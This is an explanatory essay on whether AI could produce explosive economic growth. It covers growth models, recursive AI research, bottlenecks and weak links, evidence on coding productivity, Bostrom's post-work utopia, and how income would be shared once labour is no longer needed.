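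His main objection was that bottlenecks would limit growth. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single machine. Such progress made food cheap, so farming fell from about half of American output to about 2%, and further improvements in farming hardly affect the total. Computing power per dollar has grown more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up the wider economy. He noted that self-driving cars could replace every driver, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

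Davidson suggested that AI could raise incomes a hundredfold without much new technology, by giving everyone what people who spend $1 million a year have now. Average world income was about $10,000, so this would take 18 years at 30% growth. Benjamin Jones answered that poor countries are poor largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that Davidson hadn't explained how AI would fix those. Davidson's claim that this wouldn't need much new infrastructure is hard to believe, because people who spend that much live in large houses and fly often. Builders would have to put up billions of these houses, and many of the best locations are already taken.

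They also disagreed about how much income would rise if AI did half of all tasks at no cost. Benjamin Jones estimated only 50%. Davidson assumed that people could more easily substitute one task for another, and got a fourfold increase. The model by Charles Jones and Tonetti is built around this question of substitution. By the end of the exchange, Benjamin Jones accepted that 30% growth was more plausible for about a decade than for longer, and Davidson agreed that it became less plausible the longer it continued. A decade at 30% would still make people about 14 times richer.

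### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data. If computers were about to replace workers on a large scale, productivity growth should already be speeding up, capital should be taking a larger share of income, and firms should be buying more capital as it gets cheaper. Nordhaus devised seven such tests. According to Davidson, five showed no movement towards explosive growth, and the other two showed movement so slow that it would arrive around 2100.

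Nordhaus's data ended in 2014, long before modern chatbots. Davidson took the results as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not against it later in the century. He expected warning signs to appear first in the market for AI, then in broader measures such as capital's share of income, and last in GDP. AI companies have grown very quickly since then, but American productivity growth is still only about average, so the signs have not spread far beyond the industry.

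### Epoch AI's simulation

Epoch AI turned the argument into a simulation, *GATE* (2025), that anyone can adjust online. In the simulation, investment pays for computing power and better algorithms, which allow AI to do more tasks. Cheaper labour on those tasks raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. The simulation assumes a single planner who invests to maximise everyone's consumption over time.

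In the standard version of the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth passes 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth could accelerate so much before full automation. They then added uncertain investors, companies that capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who can't change jobs. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation.

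The simulation fits the present badly. In the standard version, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. They say it's unclear why real investors spend so much less. Investors may know about obstacles the simulation leaves out. For example, it assumes software can eventually replace workers at every task without needing a robot. But it also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster.

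Epoch AI warned against treating the results of its model, *GATE* (2025), as precise predictions when it announced the model. The results are better evidence that explosive growth is consistent with standard economic theory, if AI can eventually do everything, than of when it might come. Anthropic has published a more cautious model with three scenarios for 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows 15% a year, half the threshold for explosive growth. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

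### AI research that speeds itself up

Newer work focuses on AI research, the part of the economy where machines may take over first. The loop of AI improving AI could run without waiting for factories or customers. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, published by Forethought, where Davidson now works, gives a 50% chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress once AI does the research. It puts the chance at about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips and about 80% for one in which AI helps produce more chips.

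*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops with the economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years. The result also holds with bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

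Others have questioned how well these models describe research. In a standard model, enough weak researchers can match an excellent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If so, running more copies of a mediocre AI won't keep progress going, and AI must also become able to do the hardest research tasks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that researchers need computing power for experiments and data for training, and a shortage of either could slow the loop.

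Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the loop is now. They multiply three numbers:

- **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the inputs to research have also tripled. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.
- **The effect of better AI on research.** Since companies began using AI agents to write code, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI ability has raised research productivity by about 9%, or 0.09.
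- **The effect of better algorithms on AI.** This is about 6.5, on the same index.

The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. Progress would keep accelerating on its own only if the product were above 1, which would require each point of ability to raise research productivity by at least 15%. On these figures, AI speeds up AI research, but the effect would fade without more people and computers.

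The result is very sensitive to the first number. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, which would put the return to research at 2.1 and raise the strength of the loop to about 1.2, above the threshold. But the inputs to research may have grown faster than they assumed, which would imply a weaker loop. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. We therefore can't tell from the data which side of the threshold AI research is on, though Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger.

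Other figures from 2026 show AI doing more of the work of AI research. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a figure of about four times. But lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. On tests of AI research, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but they usually fail at complex debugging.

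The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI eliminated the computing power needed for one of them, the total would only halve, and all further progress would depend on the other. Since AI does best on work that a computer can check, progress may come in spurts, slowing whenever AI runs out of easy improvements.

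### From AI research to the wider economy

None of these figures shows that the rest of the economy is about to grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI from the broad ones that raise output elsewhere. AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms and still be unable to run a hospital or repair a roof, because the data needed to learn those jobs are scarce. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years.

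A company could still turn a narrow lead into broad effects, for example by using better AI to design robots. Growth theory suggests that automating production in this way matters more than automating research. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production so fully that machines can build more machines would dramatically raise growth in nearly every model they review, while automating research alone might not. The best early evidence for Davidson's scenario would therefore come from factories. The main condition for explosive growth would be met if robots could do nearly all the work of building more robots, including mining and chipmaking, and could double their number every two or three years. Factories today still need people at almost every stage.

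## Weak links: a growth model that runs to 2200

If a robot factory still needs people for one essential task, it will eventually run short of them, however quickly machines do the rest. Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, built a growth model around such weak links. The March 2026 version of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* fits the model to American data since 1950 and then simulates the economy to 2200. Although the model includes the feedback loop behind explosive growth, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than under steady growth if AI continues past patterns.

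### Output from many tasks

In the model, production requires a fixed set of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Firms use people or machines, whichever is cheaper, so a machine takes over a task once it has improved enough to do it for less than a worker's wage.

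How far one task can hold back the others depends on the **elasticity of substitution**, written σ. It measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If *Y* is total output and *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, then

1/*Y*^*p* = *a*₁/*Y*₁^*p* + *a*₂/*Y*₂^*p* + …, where *p* = (1 − σ) ÷ σ.

The weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on add up to 1. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes *p* about 2.33. Suppose a restaurant has two equally important tasks, cooking and serving. If the cooks become ten times as productive and the waiters stay the same, the restaurant's output rises 34%. If the cooks become infinitely productive, it rises 35%. Nearly all of the possible gain from better cooking comes from the first tenfold improvement, and only better service can add much more.

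The choice of 0.3 comes partly from research on how easily firms replace workers with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies that favours an average of 0.3, and two newer papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because replacing workers with capital includes moving whole tasks from people to machines, which σ leaves out.

Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect if σ is below 1. If the share going to the owners of AI chips rose for many years while chip prices kept falling, then either machines would be taking over new tasks quickly or σ would be higher than 0.3.

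### The gain from infinite productivity

The equation also gives the effect of doing part of the economy infinitely well. Each task's share of GDP equals its share of the sum on the right-hand side. If machines do some tasks in unlimited amounts, the terms for those tasks fall to zero. When the tasks had a share *s* of GDP, the sum shrinks to (1 − *s*) times its old value, and output rises by a factor of

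(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. That makes *s* one third.

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain in GDP from infinite software | Gain in GDP from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
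| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is 0.3, the gains are small. But a 19% gain within ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the American rate for that decade. The results for cognitive work are also far more sensitive to σ than those for software, so a modest error in σ matters much more if AI can do a large part of the economy's work.

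The formula holds the amount of every other task fixed, which means that the people who used to do cognitive work do nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally useful there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) and output would rise 78% instead of 19%. The difference grows with *s*. If machines did 95% of the economy infinitely well, output would rise 3.6-fold if those workers stayed idle and 72-fold if they moved. An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, so the real gain would be somewhere in between and would rise as people retrained. The simulations do let workers move.

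### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to ask how much of past growth came from automation. One of their answers is zero, because a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The savings come afterwards, as the machine keeps improving while the worker hardly does. If the machine gets 3.6% more productive each year, it does the task for about half the original cost after twenty years.

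That 3.6% is their estimate for American business since 1950. More exactly, it is the least by which machines must have improved faster than people, in percentage points a year. TFP growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = growth from all other sources + capital's share of income × machines' lead

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The first part, which includes people getting better at their tasks, is slightly negative. This is less surprising given that the official data already subtract the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti use the example of writing an essay without a computer, which a graduate today would probably not do much better than a graduate in 1950.

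They then imagine that from 1950 onwards machines kept improving but never took over another task. The tasks machines already did would have become very cheap, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements would have affected less and less of the economy. By this estimate, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. TFP would have risen about 12% over those 73 years instead of about 2.4-fold.

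The loss is smaller in single industries, where Jones and Tonetti stop automation in 1987, so the loss has less time to build up. Car makers would have lost 57% of their TFP growth, retailers and software publishers 50% each, and computer makers 20%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, puts automation's part in past growth at "around half". The estimates of zero, half and 87% differ mostly in how much of a machine's later improvement is credited to the decision to use it. The 87% figure also assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines just as quickly if the machines had taken on no new tasks, which Jones and Tonetti admit is doubtful.

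### Asking ChatGPT how much work machines do

No official statistic records what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches sources and writes a report, after considering hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry. They first had it list 100 to 150 essential tasks for an industry that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did in years roughly a decade apart, and averaged the answers.

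In American business as a whole, the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year. In the model, workers still earn 58% of the income because the 19% of tasks they do are the weak links and are therefore scarce.

The accounting result depends on these answers. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the machines' lead over people would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and other sources could explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case, but with capital's share at 42%, the minimum loss in 2023 would be about 0.04 points. Because these figures are minimums, automation could still have mattered a great deal, but the calculation would no longer show that it had.

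An error of that size is quite possible. If the rate were half as high, starting from the same 33% in 1950, machines would have done 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%. Two careful people could easily disagree by that much about what counts as a task and when a machine does it. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, though repetition won't catch an error that ChatGPT makes every time. The result is less sensitive to σ. At 0.1, freezing automation removes at least 57% of TFP growth, and at 0.5 it removes 134%, so productivity would have fallen.

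### Two speeds and three endings

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti assume the economy spends a constant share of output on research, which makes both machines and people more productive. In one scenario, machines' productivity keeps growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as in American business since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points across the whole economy, as in computer manufacturing. People's productivity grows 0.5% a year in both scenarios, a rate the economists chose by judgment.

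History can't show whether machines will ever do the very last tasks, so they try three assumptions.

| Assumption | Business pattern, long run | Capital's share of income | Computer pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks always need people | Growth falls to 0.5% a year | Falls to 0% | Growth surges, then slows |
| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there | Growth climbs towards 19% a year | Stays near 36% | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
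| Machines eventually do everything | Growth explodes | Rises to 100% | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

On the business pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. That would make people about 2.5 times as rich as in 2020, instead of 2.2 times. (The two figures fit together only loosely. Being 13% above trend implies average growth of 2.3% from 2020 to 2060, and if growth rose steadily it would pass 2.5% well before 2075.)

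The three assumptions give almost the same path for about 75 years because they differ only about the last few tasks. People still do 19% of tasks, and if that share kept shrinking by 1.7% a year, it would take about 109 years to reach 3%. Automation speeds up during the simulation, so the share gets there sooner. Until it is close to 3%, whether machines could ever do the remaining tasks makes no difference. After that, the paths separate completely. If this simulation is right, we will not be able to tell from growth statistics for most of this century whether the economy is heading for explosive growth or near-stagnation.

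The last few tasks also determine who gets the income. If 3% of tasks always need people, machines make everything else so cheap that nearly all income goes to workers. If machines can do those tasks too, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. A kindergarten teacher would be far better off in the first economy, even though it grows much more slowly.

On the computer pattern, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040, when income is about 2.4 times what it would have been on the old trend. If there are no permanent weak links, growth then rises to infinity. As with Roodman's curve, this only means that growth becomes very fast until something outside the model, such as a shortage of land or energy, limits it. The simulation also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so its dates are too early. Jones and Tonetti offer the computer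 pattern as an extreme case and expect the real path to mix the two patterns.

### Close to the threshold

Whether growth explodes in the middle case depends on a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly ideas, automation and output reinforce one another. It works like the sum of *r* and *d* in the simpler growth equations that Davidson's argument uses. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, growth in income per person settles in the long run at

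Φ × *n* ÷ (1 − Φ),

where *n* is population growth. On the business pattern Φ is 0.95 and *n* is 1%, which gives 19% a year. On the computer pattern Φ is 2.06.

Because Φ is so close to 1, small changes in it greatly alter the long-run forecast. With Φ at 0.90 the final growth rate would be 9%, and with Φ at 0.98 it would be 49%. The assumption about population matters as much. Population growth of 1% a year would give the United States about two billion people by 2200. If the population stopped growing and Φ stayed at 0.95, growth in income per person would eventually fall to zero. The forecast to 2060 is much less sensitive to these assumptions, because the economy approaches its final growth rate so slowly that this rate hardly affects the first few decades.

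The results have already moved between versions.

| Version | Income above trend in 2040 | Income above trend in 2060 | Growth in 2040, computer pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% | 19% | not given |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| Slides, May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 13% |

The May figures come from a talk by Jones. In January, Φ was above 1 on the business pattern, so growth exploded in the middle case too. By March, Φ had fallen below 1. The forecasts for 2060 changed by a few percentage points, but the forecast for the distant future changed from explosive to steady growth.

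The elasticity seems to have changed as well. An early draft used 0.5 in its example of cognitive work and got a gain of 50%, according to the passage quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*. In the published version of Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, as Conversable Economist reports it, replacing half of all inputs to the economy raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives 19% at an elasticity of 0.2 and 35% at 0.3.

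### Aiming research at the bottlenecks

In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that firms would have a strong incentive to aim research at the tasks holding them back, because those tasks earn the most. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives this objection some support. In its model, machines learn tasks from data, and when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, more investment goes to the tasks with the least data. Automation in that model then continues until machines do every task.

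A defender of Jones and Tonetti could reply that firms have had the same incentive since 1950, so the 1.7% a year already includes whatever they achieved by working on bottlenecks. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove than they used to be. It may well do so, since a general method that can learn many tasks is easier to redirect than a single-purpose machine such as a combine harvester.

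Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third kind of labour that grows with investment in AI. This would make less difference than it appears to, because the model already lets firms build as many machines as they can afford, and those machines fully replace people at any task they can do. Digital workers would change the results only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, which amounts to faster automation.

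His point about people and machines working together is harder to reconcile with the model. Jones and Tonetti assume that each task goes entirely to one or the other, but many people use AI to do their own tasks better. If AI made people 2% more productive each year at the tasks machines can't take over, growth with permanent weak links would settle at 2% a year instead of 0.5%. Their historical estimate suggests that earlier machines did little to make people more productive at such tasks, though that estimate comes from the ChatGPT data.

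Coey also objects that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that speeds itself up, and that numbers fitted to past decades may no longer hold after the past few years of progress. He concedes that it is much easier to suggest such extensions than to build a model with them. He was writing about the January version. The March version partly answers him by adding the computer pattern, which shows what happens if AI does break with the past.

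### Robots by 2030

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) mostly accepts the model but disputes its speed. The blog forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case Jones presents, because it expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they think people will probably do for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth depends on.

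The argument is that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. According to the blog, robots now mainly lack training data, computing power and ordinary hardware engineering, none of which requires a new insight.

In the model, this change would be abrupt. To cut people's share of tasks from about 18% at the end of 2026 to 1% at the end of 2030, machines would have to take over about half of the remaining tasks every year, compared with 1.7% a year since 1950 and about 4% even in computer manufacturing. The blog's main evidence for such a jump is METR's time horizons, which cover mostly software. Jones's favourite counterexample, the slow progress of self-driving cars, is a fair warning about physical work, although that delay began well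 before the threshold Bayesian Investor describes.

The elasticity would still matter once the weak links are no longer human, contrary to another of Bayesian Investor's arguments. The blog itself forecasts that shortages of things like energy will limit growth after 2030, and a low elasticity would make such a shortage slow growth more. But a shortage of energy could end sooner than a shortage of experienced electricians, because robots can build power stations.

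### More code than software

Software is a good place to look for weak links, because AI has changed coding more than almost any other work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

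Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase in coding came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of apps didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, and estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort. That is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, though it describes one industry rather than the whole economy. If coding became 2.8 times as productive and releases rose 30%, a rough calculation with an elasticity of 0.25 implies that coding was about 57% of the cost of a release. Even infinitely productive coding would then raise the gain only to 33%. Almost any further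 gain would have to come from faster reviewing, testing and deciding what to build.

AI may take over some of that work too, and agents that code on their own are very new. Electric motors also did little for factories until owners changed the layout. Counting releases probably also misses some of the benefit, such as small programs that people write for themselves and never publish. The flat total for app use is a different kind of limit, because people have only so many hours a day to spend on apps, and automating every step of production would not give them more.

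### Harm through a single weak link

Weak links delay benefits because nearly all of them have to improve before output can rise much. Harm can come faster, as Jones points out, because breaking one link may be enough. An AI that is superb at programming can't do much for an economy short of electricians, but it could help a criminal break into the financial system or a virus laboratory.

Jones has estimated how much it would be worth paying to reduce the danger. American policymakers typically value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending around 5% of GDP a year. Jones acknowledges that the estimate leaves out how much safety the money would buy. He argues more cautiously that $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP, is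 easy to justify.

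## Deep Utopia: life and income when human work is no longer needed

In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines eventually do every task and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. The simulation gives a growth rate but doesn't cover what people would do all day or how anyone without capital would live. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what people would do. His earlier book *Superintelligence* dealt with how advanced AI could destroy humanity. Here he assumes that everything goes well and doesn't try to show that it will, so the book is a scenario at the far end of the optimistic range.

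### Three worlds with less and less to do

Bostrom sets the book at **technological maturity**, when a civilisation has gained nearly all the control over nature that technology could ever give it. This stage could be years or millennia away, according to The Independent. As a civilisation approaches it, people have fewer and fewer practical reasons to make an effort.

| World | What machines provide | What people still have a practical reason to do |
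|---|---|---|
| Post-scarcity | Plenty of goods for everyone | Some jobs |
| Post-work | All the paid work as well | Exercise, study, housework, raising children |
| Post-instrumental | Better results at almost everything, including leisure and self-improvement | Almost nothing |

In the last stage Nick Bostrom describes, for example, tiny robots could condition a person's muscles during sleep, and AI could write a new language straight into the brain (Hammerton, 2024). People could still jog or study grammar, but they would no longer get fitter or learn more by doing so. According to Bostrom's website, human nature would also become malleable, so people could choose what they enjoy.

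Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem. His answer is a culture of leisure, in which schools prepare children for conversation, art, sport and appreciating nature instead of for employment. Most of the book is about the post-instrumental world, where that answer no longer seems enough.

### What could still have value

Bostrom offers several sources of value that might survive:

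- **Pleasure.** People could feel far better than anyone does now, nearly all the time.
- **Richer experience.** With sharper minds, they could take in beauty and ideas that are beyond us.
- **Activity for its own sake.** Someone can enjoy dancing without wanting to get anywhere.
- **Artificial purpose.** People could adopt goals in order to have something to strive for, with AI designing challenges that stretch them.
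- **Ties to other people.** Arena Magazine's *a solved world* mentions honouring the traditions of one's elders, and the "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs you personally to do something.

The last of these is the most interesting because it gives people a reason to act that no machine could take over. Parenting is a good test of how far that reason extends, since The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* points out that it is one of the tasks AI does better in Bostrom's more radical scenario.

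Suppose a machine can feed, comfort and teach a three-year-old better than her father can. He then has no practical reason to cook her meals or treat her fever. Even her need for love may not require him, since the machine may be able to give her a secure attachment too. But it can't give her a relationship with her father, so if she wants him to read the bedtime story, a machine that reads better can't replace him.

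That leaves the father with a real purpose, though perhaps a smaller one than parents have today. If every hour with him meant his daughter missed something important that the machine would have given her, a loving father would have a reason to spend less time with her. His role is safest if the machine's advantage is small, or if it coaches him instead of replacing him.

### Objections, and a life built around games

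The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. If machines produce everything better, nobody in Bostrom's utopia can meet that standard. According to Hammerton, Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more opportunity to do so than we have. Bostrom builds his own theory of meaning along these lines, but he doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories or explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. So the book shows that a meaningful life in utopia is possible on one plausible theory, but not that such a life would be good overall.

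Other critics question what Bostrom assumes about people. Agatonović (2025) notes that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation, and that leisure may not replace it. Arena Magazine objects that beings who could redesign themselves would be unlikely to keep desires that evolved on the savanna. That is probably right about the distant future, but people alive when machines take over human work would still face Bostrom's problem.

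In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the Irish philosopher John Danaher defends a life built largely around games. He is answering another objection to artificial purpose, which is that it looks fake. It is hard to care about climbing a mountain on foot when a machine could put you on the summit in a minute. Danaher draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Games therefore never depended on being the most efficient way to get a result, so players can still develop skill, form friendships and achieve something difficult however good machines become.

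Chess is evidence for Danaher's view. Computers have beaten the world champion since 1997, yet the game is more popular than ever. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that people spend more in total to watch humans play than to watch programs play.

It is harder to say whether games could fill a whole life. A nurse who plays chess in the evening has other things that matter to her, and a life containing only games may seem trivial. Danaher could reply that many present jobs do little good either, and that people endure them for the money. But even if games may be better than a pointless job, that doesn't make them as good as curing a disease. Someone who cares most about helping others would lose something that no game replaces, though they would presumably still prefer a world in which nobody was ill.

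### People who already live without work

The gloomiest evidence about life without work comes from unemployment. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. People had far more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann later followed German men through the 1980s and found that losing a job reduced their life satisfaction by much more than the lost income could explain.

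But much of that harm seems to come from being out of work while others have jobs. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their days hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to have a job. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found that unemployed Americans, like employed ones, are happier on weekends, when their friends and families are free. Both results suggest that being without work would be easier in a society where nobody worked than it is now.

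Studies of how retirement affects people have had mixed results. Aspen Gorry and colleagues used the ages at which Americans qualify for pensions to separate cause from effect, and found that retiring improved life satisfaction and, after a few years, health. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, when they can first claim Social Security and many stop working.

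Lotteries come closest to an experiment, because chance decides who wins. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, a small gain that showed no sign of fading. In a related study of Swedish winners, winning reduced annual earnings by about 1% of the prize, or roughly $11,000 a year for someone who won $1 million. Most winners therefore kept working. In an American survey of 117 winners, most of whom had won large prizes, about 85% kept working, though people who answer such surveys may not be typical.

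None of these groups is much like Bostrom's utopians. Retired people have careers to look back on, and lottery winners can go back to work and be useful. The evidence suggests that adults with money and a respected place in society mostly cope well without a job. It doesn't cover people who grow up knowing that nobody will ever need their work, and it is weakest for the post-instrumental world, since retired people still do useful things such as cooking for their grandchildren.

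### Why the labour share would fall

All of this assumes that people have an income. Today most people get theirs from wages, because machines need workers. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so extra capital has tended to lower the return on capital and raise pay. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this means that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below 1.

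Under full automation, wages could rise even as the labour share of income falls towards zero. Suppose robots do exactly what workers do, so that each robot earns its owner one worker's wage. With 100 workers and 100 robots, the workers receive half of the income. With 100 workers and 9,900 robots, they receive 1%, even if nobody's pay has fallen. Forethought compares the workers to Italians, who earn less in total than the rest of the world because there are far fewer of them, but are still better off than they would be if they were alone on the planet.

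Someone without capital earns more only if output per person grows by a larger factor than the labour share shrinks. In an economy where everyone earns the same wage, average income is $50,000 and the labour share is 60%, that person earns $30,000. If output per person then rises tenfold and the labour share falls to 5%, they earn $25,000.

| Income per person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $50,000 | $500,000 |
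| Someone with no capital | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| Someone with an average amount of capital | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Someone with no capital, if a 20% tax on all income pays everyone an equal dividend | $34,000 | $120,000 |

Without the dividend, a person who owns nothing is slightly poorer even though society is ten times as rich. If the labour share had stopped at 20%, the same person would earn $100,000. The dividend quadruples the person's original pay, as long as the tax doesn't shrink the economy much.

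### Capital in the 22nd century

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel ask who would own the machines. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital also raised wages, but will probably be right once machines can run without workers.

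Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Poorer families who do have wealth mostly hold it in a house, and an ordinary house in Kansas City would contribute nothing to an economy of robots and data centres.

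Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same rate of return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

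Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing after that. If two equal fortunes grow at 7% and 5% a year, the first will be 6.6 times as large as the second after a century. Small savers may also miss the best investments, because the public can't buy into private companies, which now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Nobody could work their way up from nothing, so a family's position would depend on how much it inherited and how much it spent.

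Poor countries would face the same problem. They have caught up by bringing modern equipment to workers who had little of it, but this would no longer work if the equipment needed no workers. Natural resources would help only a little, since they earn about 5% of world income. So Amodei's hope that AI will help poor countries catch up conflicts with full automation, unless rich countries share the proceeds.

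### Doubts about the argument

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) calls a labour share of zero a "knife-edge" because it requires either that machines replace people perfectly at everything or that capital keep growing faster than labour forever. Capital keeps growing only if investors always earn enough to cover what their machines lose in value. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value a year because better models keep arriving. If savers also want 3% for waiting, each new machine has to earn at least 33% a year, however many there already are. Otherwise investment levels off, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

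The early machines could easily exceed that threshold. If a machine equivalent to one worker cost $15,000, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, and did $30,000 of work a year, it would return 200% a year before running costs. But shortages of land or energy could eventually push returns below 33%, so Albrecht is right that zero is an extreme case. Even so, if capital received 80% of income, its share would be about twice what it is now.

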